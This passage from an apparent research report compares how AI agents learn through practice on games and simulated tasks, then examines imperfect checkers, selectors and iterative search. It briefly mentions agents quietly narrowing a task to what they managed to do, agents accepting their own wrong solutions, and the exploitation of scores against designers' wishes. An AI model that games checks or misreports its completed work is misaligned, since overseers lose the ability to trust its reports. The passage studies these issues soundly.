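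Two people dropped out early, and the published results exclude them. The remaining 13 are too few for a precise average, and if people who were doing badly were more likely to give up, excluding them raises the human average. The participants also came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew Earthborne Rangers. The human median therefore comes from a small, well-motivated group, probably with more experience of games than most people, and is likely to be harder to beat than an average person's score.

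Epoch AI first published the participants' detailed results on the benchmark's page and later removed them, leaving the average and best scores as reference lines. The best human score is 21 out of 21.

### Why human and AI gains are not the same measure

For humans, Epoch AI subtracts the better score in a player's first two games from the better score in the last two, because a person can't be made to forget eight games and start again. It makes the same comparison for fatigue, injuries and travel.

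Suppose a person scores 3 and 5 in the first two games and 12 and 10 in the last two. The human learning score is 12 − 5, or 7. But the first two games did not count, so the player may have spent them exploring. If the same person had tried to score immediately and reached a score of 7, the method used for agents would have given a gain of only 5.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may overstate human learning, but it read through the participants' games and found nobody who treated the early ones as throwaways. Participants generally did not want to waste a game by learning nothing about the objectives. The game is also hard enough that beginners would probably score low even if they tried their best.

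Other differences work in the opposite direction. A participant who already knew Earthborne Rangers would start with a higher score and have less left to gain. Someone who stopped practising early had fewer games to learn from than an agent, which always had eight. The comparison can reveal a very large difference but not a small one, so a human gain of 7 and an AI gain of 5 would not show that people learn 40 per cent more.

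A cleaner comparison would use a second group of people who play only two games, both of which count. But with groups this small, differences between the players could easily be larger than the effect of practice.

### What the auditors objected to

In a July audit quoted by Epoch AI, Generality Labs called EBR-bench "extremely well constructed, rich and complex" as a game benchmark and found one fault in the software. But it doubted the claim that the benchmark measures continual learning, which here means learning that continues while an agent works.

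The auditors pointed out that an agent could carry lessons forward only through its notes and compacted summaries. They suggested switching each off to see how much it contributed. Epoch AI agreed but considered the test impractical, because models compact their history several times within a single game. An agent without notes or summaries could hardly finish one playthrough, let alone learn from ten. The short runs used to calculate the learning score are a substitute for this test, since they give the agent much less opportunity to build up notes.

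Generality Labs also wanted every model to use the same compaction method, rather than the one its developer provides, as each does now. Epoch AI found this proposal compelling but rejected it because most users would rely on the developer's method in a long task. Using the developers' methods makes the scores more realistic but harder to interpret. If one company's model learns more than another's, that may be because its compaction keeps more of the important information.

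The auditors also asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch AI declined, pointing to the 18-game runs it had already begun on 27 July. The extra games helped little in those runs, so a shortage of games does not explain why the summer's models failed to learn.

The audit covered the first version of the benchmark, although the second had appeared four days earlier. The audit did not end in a verdict; Generality Labs had not yet standardised its review format.

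### One card

Epoch AI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently.

Earlier models had played the same card without using it to full effect, but the best player in the human study had exploited it fully. Epoch AI calls this use of the card legitimate, and Stewart called it a "creative way to break" the benchmark in the organisation's newsletter.

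Epoch AI then banned the card and removed every mention of it from the reference material. It wants to measure how well a model learns the whole game, and a score of 21 out of 21 from a single trick is little evidence of that. If the best models all reach the maximum score, the benchmark also cannot show which of them learns more.

There is a reasonable case against the ban. Finding an unusually strong card is a large part of playing any deck-building game well, and the July report had criticised agents for exploring too little. The rules also changed only after a model had succeeded. However, Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed as an additional experiment.

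The ban also makes scores harder to compare. Astra's leaderboard score comes from games without the card, but the humans played when it was still legal, so the line for the best human includes an advantage that the models no longer have. Older models' scores also predate the ban. However, Epoch AI tested several models at or near the frontier and found that losing the card did not significantly change their scores, which is plausible because they had never used it well.

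### Did Astra learn the trick?

A perfect score does not show how Astra achieved it. Astra may have compared the card's text with the rules and seen the possibility before playing any games, which would be impressive reasoning but would not involve learning from practice. Or it may have played the card in an early game, noticed the effect, written it down and built its later decks around it, which would be the kind of learning from experience that the benchmark is meant to measure.

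The two explanations make different predictions about short and long runs. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the trick in any one game and always remembers it afterwards. In a ten-game run, it has a 57 per cent chance of knowing the trick before the scored games begin. In a two-game run, it has only a 19 per cent chance of finding it at all. If the agent can instead work out the trick from the rulebook alone, short and long runs should produce perfect scores about equally often.

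The example also shows that reaching "more than half" might require little skill. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of finding the trick in each game can reach it with eight practice games and reliable notes. It has to recognise a lucky discovery, record it and act on it, and the July agents failed at these steps. Independent attempts with the same 10 per cent chance would each have to find the trick again.

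If "attempts" means whole runs, each scored by the better of two games, the headline result would also partly reflect that selection. An agent that gets a perfect score in 30 per cent of its scored games would then get one in 51 per cent of its runs.

Even if Astra did learn the trick through practice, it would have learned one useful fact without becoming a better player overall. If an agent is learning the game, its fatigue should fall, its routes should get shorter, and it should complete more objectives without the card. Astra's use of the card does not raise the problem of exploiting a score against the designers' wishes in the same way, since the card was part of the game and Astra used it within the rules.

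### Gains from practice in October

The learning scores provided evidence of broader learning. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch AI describes this as a modest improvement in the ability to learn through notes and observed that more capable models also wrote better notes.

A gain of five objectives is almost a quarter of the maximum, and more than any model gained from the first strategy guide in July. But the figure is for one model in one setting. If the standard deviation between runs is again 2 objectives, comparing five long runs with five short ones would give a margin of error of about 2 objectives either way, at the 90 per cent confidence level that Epoch AI uses for its leaderboard. Ten runs of each would reduce this to about 1.5.

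The largest of several results is also likely to include some luck. If six combinations of model and setting all had a true gain of 2.5 objectives, the largest of the six gains measured with five runs of each kind would still average about 4. Opus 5.5's gain is probably real, but repeating the experiment would more likely give a smaller gain than a larger one.

Each gain of 2 to 3 objectives is close to the limit of what such an experiment can detect, but the gains are persuasive because they are consistent. If practice had no effect, the learning scores should scatter around zero, as they did at the end of July, instead of being positive for several leading models.

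Epoch AI has also built a harness in which a head agent can direct up to four subagents, each playing its own game. Epoch AI got the idea from watching agents repeat the same strategy. The head agent can give its subagents different decks, exchange messages with them and use their findings in the scored games, which stay locked until all the practice games are over.

Playing in parallel leaves fewer chances to apply lessons from earlier games. If four subagents play eight practice games in two rounds of four, they can try eight decks, but they can apply lessons from finished games only once, in the second round. A single agent playing eight games in sequence can do so seven times. The parallel setup should therefore help most when the difficulty is finding a good strategy, and least when it is learning to play one well. Fatigue is a difficulty of the second kind. So a higher score with several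 agents would not necessarily mean that any one of them had learned more.

### Training, setup or a weakness of the time

In July, Epoch AI interpreted its results as evidence that models remain fairly limited by their training data. The flat curves fit that interpretation, but they would look the same if the models generally struggled to learn from experience, even in familiar games. Because EBR-bench includes no familiar game for comparison, it can show that a model fails to learn Earthborne Rangers but not that unfamiliarity is the reason.

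The improvement in the level of play by October is just as ambiguous. Developers may have trained newer models on similar games, which would make them better from the first move. This affects the learning score less. Prior knowledge of the game should help a model in both the two-game run and the ten-game run, so subtracting one result from the other cancels most of the effect. Prior knowledge can even lower a learning score, since a model that starts at 19 objectives can gain only 2 more.

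Training could still raise the learning score if it taught models to practise, for instance by rewarding them for taking good notes over a long series of tasks. But a model could use that skill on many unfamiliar tasks, so this would be a general improvement in learning rather than just extra knowledge of one kind of game.

Poor elicitation clearly explains part of the July results. Compaction alone lowered GPT-5.5's score by almost 3 objectives, and a better guide helped more than the first one did. Poor elicitation may also have lowered the early learning scores, because Epoch AI had just switched to the later compaction setting, which proved worse for four of the five models it tested. The instructions also became clearer in August. Part of the difference between July and October could therefore come from the setup.

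It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models tested in October improved even though they still had to manage their own notes in a fairly simple harness, without the reminders and warnings that Generality Labs had recommended. As Epoch AI argues, the setup cannot have prevented a sufficiently capable model from learning, though it may have made weaker models fail a test they could have passed with more help. Running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 again under the October conditions, in both long and short runs, would show how much of the change is due to the models.

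Most likely, the July models had a real weakness in learning from their own experience, a better setup would have reduced it, and newer models have less of it. When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI's newsletter presented it as "a board game AI can't master". Three months later, Epoch AI reported average scores above the human median and occasional scores at the level of the best human. Progress was similarly fast on another card game, Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, noted that leading models could barely beat the game only months before they reached the high win rates mentioned earlier.

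Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the newsletter's November edition that it scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Most benchmarks measure what a model can do without practice, so a higher index does not imply a higher learning score. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten publications from 30 October to 18 November, including a test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real office work, but none on the board game.

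It is also unclear whether the newer models would keep improving with more games. The finding that 18 games were hardly better than 10 comes from runs that ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A model that gains 5 objectives from eight practice games might gain more from sixteen, or it might have learned all it could by the fifth. Epoch AI no longer runs the longer series as a standard experiment.

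## Other unfamiliar games and simulated tasks

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions, while Earthborne Rangers has a rulebook. This makes them a harder test of whether an agent can learn something new by acting. Unlike EBR-bench, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't give the agent a series of practice games.

### Games without instructions

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Its instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise only explain how to reply (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

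The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing video games. They considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both needed at most half as much code as two separate programs. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, and the scores below are from those 55 unless stated otherwise.

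ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The figure therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the median person who finished the level took h actions and the agent took a, the agent scores (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for using fewer actions than that person. Taking twice as many actions earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent.

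An agent could therefore score 60 per cent in total by finishing every level with about 29 per cent more actions than people needed, or by matching people on some games and making no progress on the rest. The total isn't the percentage of games the agent solved.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing at that limit would earn only 4 per cent for the level, so ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible. But the cutoff also prevents the agent from playing any later levels, so it could have a larger effect on the score of an agent that explores slowly at first and would then play well.

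### What an action count adds

With enough tries, an agent can finish a level without understanding it. The designers accepted levels that random play solves up to once in 10,000 tries. At that limit, random play has a 63 per cent chance of solving the level at least once in 10,000 tries.

An early competition in 2025 allowed for this approach because it ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Agents could take up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The top two entries searched through possible actions for a winning sequence. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and completed 18 levels. Under the current formula, an agent that solved a level in 5,000 actions when people need 50 would score 0.01 per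 cent.

A low action count shows that the agent needed little experience of the game, but it may still have used a lot of compute, because reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

The count also combines actions used to explore a game with actions used to carry out a plan. ARC Prize estimates the number used for exploration separately, by comparing good first playthroughs with the fewest actions that someone who already understood the game would need. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes changing a reasoning task in ways that either alter its underlying rule or leave it intact, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. This could help distinguish an agent that has found the rule from one whose habits happen to suit the original task.

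### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

The best scores rose quickly in 2026. All of those in the table come from ARC Prize's standard setup.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These are gains between models. None of them shows a model improving because it had played the games before.

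ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, fit that explanation. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5's output described the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. If a model can guess the rules before acting, a low action count partly measures prior knowledge. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later.

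ARC Prize had run into this problem with its earlier puzzles, which show the solver a few examples and ask for one answer. Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not include the mapping. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

### Why Astra also scored 99.9 per cent

ARC Prize reported both of Astra's scores on the same day, one for each harness. The Standard harness keeps only the model's notes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories.

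Suppose the agent uses 5,000 tokens to work out that a block moves only when a switch is on, and writes the note "switch first". With the Standard harness, it has the note on its next turn, but not the reasoning behind it or the explanations it rejected. If the note doesn't help on the next level, the agent may have to work out the rule again.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

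| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

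The Provider Adapter gave higher scores for less money at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter. Better memory rather than extra compute therefore explains the difference, though the two are connected because better memory lets the model reuse reasoning it has already done. The experiment cannot show how much preserved reasoning and compaction each contributed to the gain, because ARC Prize changed both together.

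With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly raised the score, although low effort did worse than no reasoning. Maximum effort cost little more than half as much as medium effort, probably because an agent that plays badly takes more turns, and each turn costs money. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference.

The 99.9 per cent figure is also the best of six results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites a report that a draft announcement gave 98.6 per cent, which matches the score at maximum effort. Two Stanford researchers criticised the changing figures as a sign of repeated testing under slightly different conditions. Whatever the reason for the change, the 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the gap of about 36 points between the harnesses.

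OpenAI had made a similar complaint about the Standard harness in July. Bigio and Sanders, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, recommended keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction, as OpenAI's own products do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. The setups measure different things, but the dispute affects how to read the rise to 62.7 per cent, because a model using the Standard harness can gain by writing better notes as well as by reasoning better.

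More elaborate harnesses don't always help on new games. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0 both with and without the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, which may be why it worked across the whole private set.

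### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize compared the number of actions Astra and humans took, running Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. These figures do not apply to the Standard harness.

The human median for each level includes only people who completed it, which makes it harder to beat than a median for everyone who tried. But Astra could keep written notes, while people had no scratch pad. Astra also cost much more, at about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

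ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. With practice, a model that fits the pattern ARC Prize found would keep scoring low until it discovered the rule, and then its score would jump, like that of the Harbour agent that discovers insurance.

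Some developers have built agents that carry learning between ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 agent that updates its parameters as it plays and keeps the changes across games and levels. Its developer reported a score of 63.1 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize does not normally verify such scores. The entry includes no score for the same agent without the carried-over learning.

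### SpireClimb

Epoch AI's SpireClimb, introduced in October 2026, tests models on Slay the Spire, a game with far more randomness and longer playthroughs. The agent has to choose a strategy, find the right things to click on the screen, and play for long stretches without help.

Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the easiest setting. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent and Astra 17 per cent, while the other models tested won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85 per cent at that setting.

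The rapid progress mentioned earlier is a difference between older and newer models. Mantell and Stewart don't mention models carrying notes or lessons from one run to the next, which AgenticSTS allowed, and they don't compare each model's early runs with its late ones. SpireClimb's published win rates therefore don't show whether any model gets better by playing.

Astra's win rate at the hardest setting of the 2026 sequel is 35 per cent, about double its rate in the original, but top players also do better in the sequel, winning about 95 per cent. Astra's win rate rose from a fifth of the top players' rate to more than a third, but it fell further behind in wins per loss, with the top players' ratio going from about 28 times Astra's in the original to 35 times in the sequel. Whether Astra narrowed the gap depends on the measure, so the comparison cannot show how much unfamiliarity hurt Astra's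 performance.

The sequel is also a limited test because it closely resembles the original. The newsletter writer Bayjinger found that highly successful players of the sequel had often spent about a thousand hours on the original and thought their experience transferred quite directly. A model with good knowledge of the original probably has some of the same advantage.

### A simulated humanoid robot

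Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included practice in a benchmark it released on 25 November 2026. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a language model writes code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced. The ten tasks include household and industrial work, such as loading a dishwasher and moving boxes.

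Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. It then faced scenes with different room layouts and lighting, so a saved list of exact movements would be of little use, while advice such as "approach the table from the open side" might still help.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average of 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 46.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, up from 29.1 for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7, up from 33.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

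Every model had the same five practice runs, so these gains could come from better initial skills, better use of practice, or both. Laurente-Ticong reports no condition without practice, so the results cannot show that practice helped at all, even though the final scenes were new.

Measuring the benefit of practice would require running each model on the same final scenes with no practice and no saved instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. If it completed 50 of 100 without practice, the gain would be 11 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, assuming the attempts are independent. Detecting a modest benefit would therefore take several hundred attempts.

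Five practice runs did not solve the robot's trouble with grasping. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and all nine together placed only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. The models shelved boxes only by pressing them between the robot's palms. All nine, however, earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found a similar pattern when GPT-6 Astra was tested on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark. The model did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging digits into the largest possible number, and badly on precise movements.

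Even so, failures of movement may not come from the model itself. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, the company Robocurve gave Astra better control software but kept the same limit on calls to the model. Astra's success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average AI cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. As with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, a better setup improved the results while using less compute.

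### What the differences can explain

The environments differ in several ways at once. The table lists those most likely to affect how well an agent can learn.

| Environment | Feedback | Randomness | Length | Likely presence in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | The screen after every action, but no stated goal | None | Minutes for a person | Private games, but a public format |
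| EBR-bench | Objectives during play, but slow feedback on the choice of deck | Card draws | 2–4 hours for a person | Probably little |
| SpireClimb | Early choices may matter only in the last fight | High | Hundreds of decisions | A lot for the original, less for the sequel |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Visible results of each movement | Changed rooms and lighting | One practical task | Familiar chores, but probably little practice with this robot |

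Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the results. Astra did almost perfectly on private puzzle games with no instructions, but it lost five of six runs at the hardest setting of a game familiar to models.

But these scores use different standards, which may explain much of the apparent difference between the games. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with members of the public, while the hardest setting of Slay the Spire challenges experts. Human players win only 16 per cent of games at the sequel's easiest setting, according to developer figures reported by The Decoder, so Astra's 98 per cent at the original's easiest setting is probably far above what an ordinary player achieves. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI compares models with a small group of motivated players, and the best models now exceed that group's median.

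Randomness and delayed feedback are still plausible obstacles to learning. Junpei Komiyama, who worked on the Slay the Spire system AlphaDefect, told the Japanese games site AUTOMATON that a card taken early may win the final boss fight or cause a loss long before it. He also said that luck can make a good strategy lose or a bad one win.

In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single test can rule out a wrong idea. Suppose that in a game of chance one strategy wins 17 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. An agent that looked only at wins and losses would need about 400 games with each strategy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would learn almost nothing from ten practice games, however good its notes were. It could learn faster by studying individual fights, but only if it judged correctly which decisions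 had mattered.

The developer of a program called Amber Eye trained it from scratch on Slay the Spire by having it play the game and updating its parameters, according to the Japanese news site GIGAZINE. When only winning earned a reward, the program lost so often that it learned to rate every action as hopeless. The developer therefore also rewarded it for getting further and preserving health, and it won its first game after about 460,000 tries. A language model starts with far more knowledge, so it should need fewer games, but it too can learn more from a fight it barely survived than from the final result alone.

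The data support firm conclusions only where researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. The harness comparison shows that better memory raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and EBR-bench's short and long runs give some evidence that practice now helps. Comparing scores across games cannot show whether randomness, slow feedback, length or unfamiliarity caused the differences.

Researchers could separate the effects of these features by changing one at a time in a single game. In Harbour, they could fix the timing of the storms, show the cost of each uninsured ship immediately, shorten the game to six rounds, or give the agent a full strategy guide. Running the original and these four variants with and without practice would show which feature most affects how much an agent gains from playing again.

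## Optimising toward a score

A score can help an agent choose which of several attempts to keep and see which changes improve the next one. Games have built-in scores, but for most other work somebody has to build a checker, such as a set of software tests or a model that judges answers. These checkers make mistakes, so every further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

### Wrong answers that pass

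The coverage figures given earlier assume that a checker recognises every success and accepts nothing else. Suppose instead that it accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and that the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. On each attempt, the agent produces a correct answer with probability p, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

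p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so making more attempts cannot raise the result. With f = 0.05, the accepted answer is correct 90 per cent of the time if p = 0.3, but only 17 per cent of the time if p = 0.01. If p = 0, every accepted answer is wrong. A weak checker therefore does the most damage on the tasks the model is worst at, which are also the tasks where people are most likely to run extra attempts. For 90 per cent of accepted answers to be correct at p = 0.01, the checker could accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers.

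The table applies the checker with f = 0.05 to the earlier example of 100 tasks, where p is 0.3 on 40 of them, 0.01 on 30 and zero on the other 30. The agent stops working on a task as soon as the checker accepts an answer.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tasks with no accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
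| 100 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 0.2 |

Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 3 correct answers and 31 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is four attempts per task, even if compute is free.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument and tested it on two sets of short programming problems. They used each set's original tests as the checker and many more tests to find out which programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. The effect came largely from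 a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would remove much of it.

Checkers also reject correct answers. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) extends the formula to cover this. If a checker accepts correct answers with probability t, then tp replaces p, except in the term (1 − p)f. Rejecting correct answers leads to more attempts, which gives wrong answers more chances to pass. At p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17 to 9 per cent.

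The value of f depends on the model as well as the checker, so anyone who switches to a better model has to measure it again. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o, probably because a better model's mistakes are subtler. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a stronger model even when its f is higher. For example, if a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, about 3 per cent of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12 per cent for a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015.

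Asking more judges does not reliably help, because judges share mistakes. In Iyengar's data on 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement made almost no difference on these problems, though it added as much as 4.8 points on a set of difficult science questions.

Iyengar recommends measuring the model and the checker on a small set of tasks with known answers, then dividing the budget accordingly. On familiar benchmarks, this came within a point of the best division in hindsight. For an unfamiliar task, there may be no similar tasks with known answers to measure them on.

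### Choosing among an agent's attempts

After an agent makes several attempts at a long task, its owner usually has to choose one to submit, and published figures sometimes leave out the difficulty of choosing. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) reports that four attempts raised a web agent's success on one benchmark from 35.3 to 60.5 per cent, with a judge model selecting the best outcome. But it labels the higher figure pass@4, a measure that normally does not depend on a judge's choice.

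In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected one. Success rose from 83.1 per cent with a single attempt to 86.5 per cent with selection, while perfect selection would have reached 92.1 per cent. Gemini's selection achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

A selector can do better if it inspects the work itself. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared selectors on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five attempts each. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on 3, so the choice of attempt mattered only on the other 36. A model that scored written records of the attempts chose a successful one on 24 of these. On 14 tasks, its scores for the top two attempts differed by less than 0.02.

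The new system got 30 of the 36 right using the same underlying model. It works out the requirements from the task description alone, without seeing the agent's account of its work, and then runs checks on the files and programs the agent left behind. An agent therefore cannot pass by quietly narrowing the task to what it managed to do. However, Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any candidate tied for first place was correct. The system's coarse verdicts can easily tie, so someone who had to submit a single candidate would probably do somewhat worse.

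Selection can also happen during an attempt. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed several commands at every turn and a second model picked one before anything ran. This can stop a bad command before it does damage, and it doesn't need a separate copy of the computer for every attempt. The table gives success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with results from two selector models combined.

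| Model proposing commands | One option per turn | Four options | Eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

These gains required between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many output tokens. For K2-Horizon, eight options were no better than four. K2-Horizon improved mainly because fewer attempts overran the context window or ended in errors, while its share of wrong submissions hardly changed. But Qwen's share of wrong submissions fell from 44.9 per cent with one option to 34.6 per cent with eight.

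The selectors, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were stronger than the models they guided. Kimi K3 solves about 88 per cent of the tasks on its own, though with a different harness. Some of the gain may therefore come from the selector's ability rather than from having more options. Having each model select among its own proposals would separate the two effects.

Agents also check their own work before they stop. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the first complete solution in each attempt by ten agents and ran the official tests on it. The agents almost always checked that solution, but they recognised only 61 per cent of the wrong solutions as wrong, so f was just under 0.4. When an agent found no error, its solution was correct 52 per cent of the time.

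The agents repaired only 49 per cent of the errors they had correctly detected. Their success rate still rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the last, so an unreliable check can be worth running if the agent can use the results.

### Searching with a score

Repairing a solution after a failed check is a simple form of iterative search. A longer search repeats four steps:

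1. **Propose.** A model writes a candidate, such as a program that packs boxes into a lorry.
2. **Measure.** A checker runs the candidate and gives it a score.
3. **Keep.** The harness stores the best candidates with their scores.
4. **Vary.** The harness puts some of the stored candidates in the model's prompt and asks for a better version, which it measures in turn.

Best-of-k uses only the first three steps, so each attempt starts from scratch. Suppose each new version has a 10 per cent chance of improving the program by one point. If every improvement leaves room for another that is just as easy to find, a search with 100 versions gains about 10 points. The best of 100 independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding the same first improvement, gains one point.

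But improvements usually get harder to find. If the chance that a new version improves the score halves after each improvement, the first takes about 10 versions, the second 20 and the third 40. A hundred versions then gain about three points, and each further point takes twice as many versions as the one before. EdgeBench's twelve-hour runs show the same general pattern of diminishing returns.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies iterative search to computer programs. It stores a varied collection of candidate programs, and Google's Gemini models propose changes to them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. An algorithm from 1969, applied repeatedly, needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. Its developers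 reported that it needed thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, their earlier system, had used millions.

These results show that search can produce solutions that were not in the training data. But the developers chose problems for which a program can score every candidate, and the models already had most of the programming and mathematical skills needed for the search.

### More labour on RE-Bench

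METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, used its RE-Bench benchmark (2024) to compare agents with human experts at different time budgets. The benchmark has seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks, and agents can usually see their scores while they work. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

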